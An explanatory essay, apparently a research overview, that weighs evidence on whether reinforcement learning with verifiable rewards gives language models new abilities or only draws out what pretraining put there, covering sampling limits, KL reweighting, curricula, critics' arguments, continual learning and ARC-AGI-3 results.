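| Millidge | 3 years | about 5 years |
| O'Neill | about 1 year, or 2 if the work goes through a browser | 5 to 10 years |

When asked what technical problem could prove them wrong, Millidge described AI that becomes extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never quite manages the real world. He thinks this unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice. Schulman said that each new model amazes people, and some call it AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb because its judgement is weak somewhere. He couldn't say how many more times this cycle would repeat.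 Even if his own forecast is right, Millidge expects a long tail of fields to lag behind the rest, because nobody will have used the compute needed to train AI on them, though it could in principle learn them.

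## The case that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there

If reinforcement learning adds no new ability to a model, scaling RLVR on a fixed base model would eventually leave no more abilities to draw out. Someone who holds this view can still expect AGI within a few years if they think base models will keep improving.

### Pachocki's two stages

Pachocki, writing for OpenAI in November 2026, argues that pretraining creates abilities and later techniques elicit them, though he admits this picture is simplified. His evidence is that as pretraining loss fell, abilities appeared that nobody had predicted from the loss itself: GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. OpenAI then trained that last ability further, which led to the reasoning models. More recently, the company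 had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive after it upgraded to a model with a lower loss. But Pachocki doesn't compare two base models that had the same reinforcement learning, so the timing alone can't show how much pretraining contributed.

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability without changing the loss, so two systems with the same loss can differ enormously in what they can do. He can answer that the ability was latent in the base model, but he then has to define "latent". If every ability that shows up after reinforcement learning counts as having been latent, no experiment could count against his view. The obvious definition is that an ability is latent if the base model already produces right answers with some reasonable frequency.

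The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also less firm than the picture suggests, because a developer needn't finish the first before starting the second. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved partway through pretraining. Reinforcement learning was effective even on very early copies, and it often matched the usual method of training on worked examples first and then applying reinforcement learning. These results don't settle which stage creates the model's abilities.

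### Training needs a lucky attempt

The theoretical argument starts from the fact that a model has to produce a right answer before training can reinforce it. If the model solves a question with probability *p* = 0.0001 on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, or about 0.16%, and the model learns nothing from a group without one.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had about 333,000 groups of 16 attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt, p, had been 0.0001 for every question throughout the run, about 530 of those groups would have contained a success. With p at one in a million, about five would have. Success on any particular question is unlikely, because each question comes up only a few times. Ten visits would give it 160 attempts, and with p = 0.0001 the chance of even one success would be 1.6%.

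Changing the scoring rule changes how much rare successes count. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what several common methods maximise. The simplest, REINFORCE, maximises p, the model's chance of success, averaged over questions. GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p), and training only on the right answers maximises something close to log(p). Because these functions have different slopes, a small improvement at p = 1% counts about five times as much under the arcsine as under plain p, and a hundred times as much under the logarithm. But all three are functions of p, and training can estimate their slopes only from the model's attempts, so changing the function doesn't help if every attempt fails.

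*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how much deliberate exploration can help. The limit depends on the coverage coefficient, which is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need checking, but the computation needed to generate answers still grows at least in proportion to the coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on how strongly training penalises drift from the base model.

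This is the strongest theoretical result on the elicitation side, since it covers every algorithm in the framework, including those not yet invented. But the framework describes only models in which training adjusts weights on a fixed set of features, as if every layer of the network but the last were frozen. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step requires coverage only of each step, not of the whole solution. For example, if a solution takes 20 right choices and the base model makes each with probability one half, its chance of getting the whole solution right is about one in a million.

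### Reweighting the base model's answers

Suppose sampling were free. There is a second argument about where training would end up even then. Take one question, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the weight of a penalty for leaving the base model. The aim is to find the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

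The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π has moved from π₀. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation needs a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant, gives

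π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

So the best distribution is the base model's own, with each answer scaled up according to its reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every right answer grows by the same factor, e^(1/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A total chance *p* of being right becomes

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

With β = 0.2 the factor is about 148:

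| Base model's chance of a right answer | Optimum with β = 0.2 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most to the argument. Zero times any factor is zero, so reweighting never adds an answer that the base model can't give. It also keeps the relative frequencies of correct answers the same, so if the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the model at the optimum does too.

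Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned this into a general claim about RLVR. They define a model's support as the set of correct answers to which it assigns a probability above zero, and their theorem states that standard RLVR can't extend the base model's support. So as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't end up above the base model's. They describe RLVR as a conservative reweighting of what the base model already does.

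The formula constrains real training less than this suggests. With DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.001, the factor is e^1000, or about 10^434, so the optimum is near-certain success on any question the base model has even a tiny chance of solving. Almost all of the practical limit therefore comes from sampling. The formula also can't explain why a trained model would lose answers, because Wu and colleagues prove in an appendix that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k for any *k*. If trained models solve fewer problems than their base models within thousands of attempts, as they mostly did in Wu's own tests, the cause must be some difference between actual training and ideal reweighting.

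### Small probabilities and shared weights

Taken literally, the theorem about support rules out nothing, because a language model hardly ever assigns a probability of exactly zero. Its last step, the softmax, gives every possible token a positive probability, so every finite string has one too, including any correct proof that fits in the output.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small cutoff such as 0.0001. They then prove a bound on how much probability one update can give to answers below the cutoff. But the bound contains the term √(2δ), where δ is the divergence from the base model that training has allowed so far. Raising a question from 1% to 60%, as in the table, takes a divergence of about 2.1, which makes this term about 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, an upper limit of 2 rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore informative only for models that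 training has barely changed. What remains of the argument is the practical claim that some answers are so rare that no feasible amount of sampling will find them.

Even that claim treats *p* as fixed until the first success, and it isn't. The derivation handles each question separately, whereas a network answers all of them with the same weights, so success on one question changes the odds on others. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a very clean demonstration with multiplication. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using GRPO with 8 attempts per question:

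- On 3-digit or 4-digit numbers alone, accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps.
- On 5-digit numbers alone, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps, as the sampling argument predicts.
- On a mixture of every length from 3 to 9 digits, each length began to improve shortly after the one below it, and even 9-digit problems reached some accuracy.
- On a mixture of only 3, 6 and 9 digits, progress stalled for long periods and 9-digit accuracy never left zero.

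In the successful run, training on shorter problems raised the model's chances on longer ones until it began to solve some of them, even though it was never shown a worked 5-digit multiplication.

Huang and colleagues' theory explains why this works. In their simplified setting, a language model solves a problem of *L* steps with probability roughly Δ^L (ignoring lucky guesses), where Δ measures how reliably it gets one step right. At Δ = 0.5, it solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on short problems raises Δ to 0.9, it solves the same problem 12% of the time. The calculation of 0.16% was correct for the model at that moment, but it was a bad forecast of how the model would do after some practice on easier problems.

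Proponents of the elicitation view can fairly reply that the theory assumes the model can already carry out each single step, and that reinforcement learning only teaches it to chain the steps together, so pretraining still supplied the parts. But "drawing out" then includes building long procedures that the base model would almost never have produced, and that may be all the novelty needed for scaling to lead to AGI. Defending the view this way removes much of its reason for pessimism about RLVR.

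The stalled runs do support the pessimists in one respect. Intermediate problems have to be close together in difficulty. They are easy to generate for multiplication, but for an open research problem, someone would have to find or invent them. Huang and colleagues also varied only the length of a problem, while a hard real-world problem may need a rare skill that no easier problem exercises.

A stronger teacher can also help a model learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. They repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and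 the trained models solved 226 of them. The result is encouraging for developers, but it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found.

### What each side has to show

Neither theorem settles the dispute, so experiments have to. Both sides predict that reinforcement learning will raise ordinary accuracy, so a rise doesn't favour either. To show that reinforcement learning creates ability, its defenders need problems that the base model fails to solve even in a very large number of attempts and that the trained model solves reliably, with sound reasoning and without borrowed solutions. Easy benchmarks are useless for this. The base model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 99.6% of one popular set of maths problems when it had 8,192 attempts, which left almost no problems that only the trained model could solve.

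A base model's failures are limited evidence too. If it fails a problem 8,192 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about one training group in 170 would contain a success, which might be enough to learn from. Defenders of the elicitation view also can't rely on failures in runs that were short or that went straight to hard problems, as Huang and colleagues' 5-digit run did. They need to show that coverage stays the same after long training with plenty of compute and a mixture of problems that gradually increase in difficulty. Their case would be stronger still if they could predict, from the base model's answers alone, which problems training will make solvable.

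Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also promoted correct moves that had been nearly absent, and sometimes strengthened wrong ones. "Nearly absent" meant a probability below 5%. A move with a 5% probability appears at least once in 56% of groups of 16 attempts, so much of this result is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities rather than discovering new ones.

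### What a forecaster should watch

If pretraining creates the capabilities, forecasters should watch base models. Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as the main quantity to track. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's internal code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

Shen and colleagues' results give this some experimental support. Among models given the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss ended up better at puzzles. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the low end of the compute range and 0.99 at the high end. More pretraining data also made performance improve faster during later reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics. These are small models, and the correlation could also arise if reinforcement learning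 creates new ability but does so more easily in models with better pretraining.

Loss can also mislead. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that later training depends on coverage, meaning whether the model keeps a usable probability on rare good answers, and that an average over tokens can hide this. In the paper's experiments on a graph puzzle, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. But the paper also proves that predicting the next token tends to produce good coverage, which helps explain why loss has been such a useful guide. Forecasters should use both the loss and the base model's pass@k at large *k* on difficult tasks when they can get them.

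If reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, its gains should run out near the base model's coverage, the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves 5% of a set of problems on the first try and 90% within thousands of attempts. Reinforcement learning could then raise first-try accuracy steeply for a long time. As accuracy nears 90%, gains should level off however much compute the developer adds, and they should resume with a better base model. Continued gains well past the base model's coverage would count against this view.

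Even if reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, it may still deserve a growing share of compute. In the chess experiments, the best share to devote to it rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. This view is also compatible with fast progress. In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord could still point to a stall in pretraining, since OpenAI had quietly retired GPT-4.5, which used ten times more of it. On the elicitation view, a lasting stall would also have capped the gains from reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show a steep improvement, and Pachocki thinks AI systems could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

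Such advances would help less with skills that people have rarely written down. Chen and colleagues' guarantees assume that the training data already contains good answers to the task at a reasonable rate, and a model can't get coverage from data that lacks it.

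## The case that general intelligence needs a different way of learning

Some critics don't expect better base models or more RLVR to produce general intelligence, and their reasons differ enough that one could be right while the others are wrong. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to what language models learn from. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, object to starting with imitation. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, thinks models generalise much worse than people do. Patel and Lambert are more worried that the weights stop changing after release.

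### World models

LeCun ran AI research at Meta for twelve years, then left to start AMI Labs. In July 2026 he told an audience that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In September he said again, at Sciences Po in Paris, that they are not a viable path to human-like systems, according to *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (Alliancy, 2026).

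LeCun's main argument is that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than a language model gets from text. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports his estimate that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. At about 3 bytes per token, that is 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, as LeCun usually assumes, that makes 115 trillion bytes from vision alone. Much of what a child learns this way, such as how a full cup behaves when it tips, is knowledge that people rarely write down.

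Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of visual data carries much less information than a byte of text. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without most of the data LeCun counts.

LeCun wants to build a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas a language model predicts the next token. This lets JEPA ignore details that don't matter. A second system would use these predictions to try out actions in simulation before taking them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, to move objects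 it had not seen before. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

If language models had no usable grasp of the physical world, they should be bad at controlling robots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do. It unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, it beat most systems built specifically for robots. It is still far less dexterous than a toddler, but it has improved in the area where LeCun's argument implies language models should struggle most.

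LeCun has also said that language models retrieve solutions and don't invent them. That claim is harder to defend now that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a narrower claim in a position paper, which The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* summarises. Zahavy thinks language models are good at deduction and at generalising from examples, but bad at inventing a cause for which no words exist yet. He proposes adding world models in which a system can run experiments, and expects language models to remain part of such systems.

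### Experience instead of imitation

Sutton's Bitter Lesson is the observation that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Many people take it as an argument for scaling language models, but Sutton disagrees because the text these models learn from is also human knowledge.

Sutton and Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, set out an alternative in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, over months or years. Rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate when the goal is fitness, rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. Sutton went further in an interview with Patel that September. He said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, so it gets no feedback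 when it is wrong about the world. He doubted that such a model was a good starting point for learning from experience.

RLVR already partly meets this demand, since the model acts and a program responds. Researchers still disagree about whether pretraining on human text helps or hinders.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that training a model to predict text makes it harder for the model to learn to reason. A model can often predict the next token from surface patterns without learning the reasoning behind a text. They think this leaves it in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though a much better one exists. Their example to follow is AlphaZero, which learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had first trained on them.

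DeepMind changed several things between those two programs, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 Go board. The first agent learned by imitating the games of the top 100 players. The second began the same way, then trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the play it had learned by imitation. The third trained with reinforcement learning from the start. It won every game against the first agent. Against the second, it won 66% of games when the penalty weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

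The penalty seems to cause most of the harm here. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both routes could end in equally good play. But they argue that language models need the penalty, because without it the models start to produce gibberish that still earns rewards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence against that. Its reasoning mixed languages but was very effective with a penalty weight of only 0.001, though weights from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable.

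Han and colleagues also gave models simple tasks in two deliberately awkward programming languages, Brainf**k and Befunge, with the rules and examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. The models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. But o1, the only model tested that had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the rest at Brainf**k, even though it sorted five-element lists correctly only 1% of the time. That fits the view that reinforcement learning improves pretrained models at least as well as it fits the view that pretraining is a trap.

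This experiment did not involve training a language model by reinforcement learning from scratch, which Han and colleagues consider infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. They propose starting with synthetic tasks that use few symbols, gradually widening the vocabulary, and keeping knowledge in an external memory, separate from the network that reasons. No one has yet shown that reasoning learned this way carries over to ordinary language.

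### How much one attempt can teach

Starting from scratch is hard because a beginner's failures carry very little information. Patel explained why in a November 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, using this formula:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A sample is one thing to learn from, either a token in pretraining or a whole attempt in reinforcement learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

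Take a question whose answer is a single token, and suppose that the model gives the right one with probability *p*, its pass rate. Showing it the right answer provides −log₂(*p*) bits, because a less expected answer teaches more. Telling it only whether its own answer was right provides at most

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

When a model's pass rate is 1%, showing it the right answer provides −log₂(0.01), or about 6.64 bits of information. Telling it only whether its own answer is right provides at most 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits on average, roughly 80 times less.

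| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Most bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Above 50% the verdict is worth more. But scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so a model that starts near zero spends most of its training in the upper rows. Its progress there is also erratic, because most batches contain no success and an occasional lucky attempt produces a very large update.

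The table shows how critics of current training can disagree with each other. Someone who wants to skip imitation has to start in the top row, where Patel argues that reinforcement learning is at its worst. AlphaZero avoided this problem through self-play, which kept its chance of winning near 50%. But tasks like building a company or running an experiment have no opponent that adjusts to a beginner's level.

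Longer tasks also reduce how much a model learns per unit of computation, because each pass-or-fail result takes more computation to produce. In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that a model can gain roughly 3 bits from each token late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. If an attempt takes a million tokens, the gap grows to a factor of 3 million. A 1% pass rate makes it another 12 times larger. Overall, Ord estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

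Developers can avoid some of this by training on individual steps instead of whole tasks. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert interprets OpenAI's description of Deep Research, a product that writes long reports from web sources, as an example. He thinks reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at each step, while prompting and longer runs put the steps together. If so, the feedback arrives sooner, but the model gets no reward for the quality of the finished report. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training directly on attempts of 1 million to 100 million tokens, though he noted that simple methods had already beaten more elaborate ones in mathematics and code.

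Reinforcement learning provides few bits, but a small amount of information can greatly change a model's performance when it concerns exactly the task at hand. Patel and Ord both grant this. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so the right-or-wrong feedback it received contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. That feedback raised its AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. At 3 bits per token, the text used to train its base model contained about 5.5 terabytes of information. But much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, has very little value.

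If reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, that would explain R1-Zero's results, because choosing among habits a model already has takes fewer bits than building new ones. The calculation can't rule this out, but it does show that a training method that provides less information isn't necessarily less useful by the same proportion.

Developers can also raise the number of bits. If they choose problems the model solves about half the time, each attempt provides 12 times as much information as at a 1% pass rate. They can also give partial credit, or train a second network to predict the final reward partway through an attempt and end hopeless attempts early. But DeepSeek had little success with rewards for individual reasoning steps, and Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit, even if the score is very precise.

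Denser feedback has worked well where a stronger model is available to provide it. The smaller model writes an attempt, and the stronger one supplies its own probabilities for every token, so the smaller model gets feedback throughout the attempt rather than only at the end. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a model of 8 billion weights that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while the denser method raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as the teacher, so the method helps smaller models catch up more than it helps the best ones advance.

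### Generalising from little experience

Ord suspects that the lack of information limits the breadth of models' abilities rather than their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training.

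Sutskever's criticism starts from the same weakness. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best. The other practises for 100 hours, does quite well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks today's reinforcement learning produces models more like the first student. He divides recent history into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and Transformer quotes him as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

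People learn to drive with far less practice than AI systems. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, because a learner driver has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped for both. Sutskever responds that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them for those. He infers that people have a better learning method as well as a better starting point, but he hasn't published what he thinks that method is.

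Others blame the training data. The Decoder reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, says models generalise poorly and most valuable work depends too much on context to fit into an environment with a grader. He thinks companies will need to spend more than $100 billion to collect the right data. His solution keeps the current approach, whereas Sutskever thinks the approach itself needs to change. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher whom The Decoder also cites, suggests that recent models are becoming more specialised, but gives himself only about a 40% chance of being right.

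### Learning on the job

A model might generalise well and still fail to learn anything permanently. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but has never had an internship. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a developer's compute goes to serving users, and none of it improves the model. Yet deployment exposes a model to an organisation's particular habits and to the mistakes the model tends to make there. Some of this work can also be attempted only once.

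Lambert distinguishes two things that could look like continual learning. In the first, a developer can continue one reinforcement learning run for months and periodically release a copy of the model. Users would see steady improvement, but the model would not be learning from them. In the second, a model would notice its own failures in use and update its weights, which Lambert thinks would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough. Reasoning models were easier to predict because they scaled up chain-of-thought prompting, which already worked, by a factor of 10 or 100.

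Optimists answer that a model could fit a new employee's first six months into its context window. Someone who reads, hears or says 150 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 72,000 words, or roughly 9 million words (about 12 million tokens) over 125 working days. A million-token window would hold about two working weeks. Images and screen recordings would add much more, but most of a working day isn't worth remembering and a model can keep notes and discard the rest, so the length looks like an engineering problem.

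Patel has two further objections to learning in context. The first is that a model has to store working data for every token in its context, so it needs more memory as it learns. People compress their experience instead, and he thinks this helps them generalise. He points to people who can recall long tables of random numbers years later, which is closer to how a model uses its context than to ordinary learning. His second objection is that what a model learns in one customer's context doesn't reach the next customer unless it is trained into the weights.

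The value of the last step depends on the goal. Good notes may be enough for a firm that needs its own assistant to improve, but probably not for a single system that gets better at everything from everyone's experience. Lambert thinks a memory of past chats and corrections can already provide much of what continual learning would. He would rather companies didn't run models that adapt their weights to each user, because social media feeds already show how powerful rapid personalisation can be.

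Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), may be working on this. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that the company's first model would apparently update its weights while reading a document. The report relied on an investor and unnamed experts, and Sutskever had not commented.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Researchers can measure quite directly how fast a model learns within a single session. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and a list of permitted actions and has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge.

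A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person playing for the first time. If the person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the score for that level is

min(1, (h / a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. According to ARC Prize's documentation, only actions that affect the game are counted, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a model needs, not how much computation.

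According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two participants beat each game, and the testers revised or dropped games that were too hard. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that everyone can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the baseline at launch in March 2026 as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's documentation uses the upper median player, a more lenient standard, so early and late scores may not be exactly comparable.

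The change since then is far too large for that to explain. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest results, which came out on 4 December:

| Results from | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
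| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The two harnesses differ in what the model remembers. The standard one lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. But that harness contains no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI's similar set-up only tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A good memory and a good model both seem necessary for a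 high score. This is decent evidence, in the dispute over continual learning, that better use of context can substitute for changing the weights, at least for the length of a game.

The way models play has changed too. In May, ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Opus worked out that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined the two facts into a plan. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and using them to plan. These rules are a world model in a simple sense, and LeCun considers this kind of system unsuited to building one. However, the rules of a small grid are much easier to write down than those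 of a real environment such as a kitchen.

Outside programmers had got the same behaviour from models in July without any training. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything they had seen, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, using Fable 5 for the games Opus did poorly on. So the models could already learn these rules before they did so unprompted.

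Developers may, however, have trained their models to play this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5, unlike its earlier models, after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. If he is right, some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the narrow practice that Ord and Sutskever criticise.

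Less formal tests suggest wider ability. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny programmable keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. The model studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how the lights and the knob worked, then wrote six working games on the first try. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual work on a computer, though he still finds important areas where it is well behind people.

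## Do trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

Outsiders can't test the base models behind GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so these systems' results don't show how much reinforcement learning added to their ability. Researchers can give an open model the same problems before and after RLVR and compare which ones it solves. The best-known experiment of this kind supported the sceptics.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) mostly tested models that other groups had already trained. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Their six problem sets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. They drew 128 answers per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the smallest ones, then computed pass@k for every k up to that number.

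With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version at k = 128. Two models with especially strong AIME scores led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at k = 1, but were also overtaken at higher k. The results were similar for programming and for maths problems with images, although the starting models in those comparisons had already had some post-training.

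The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

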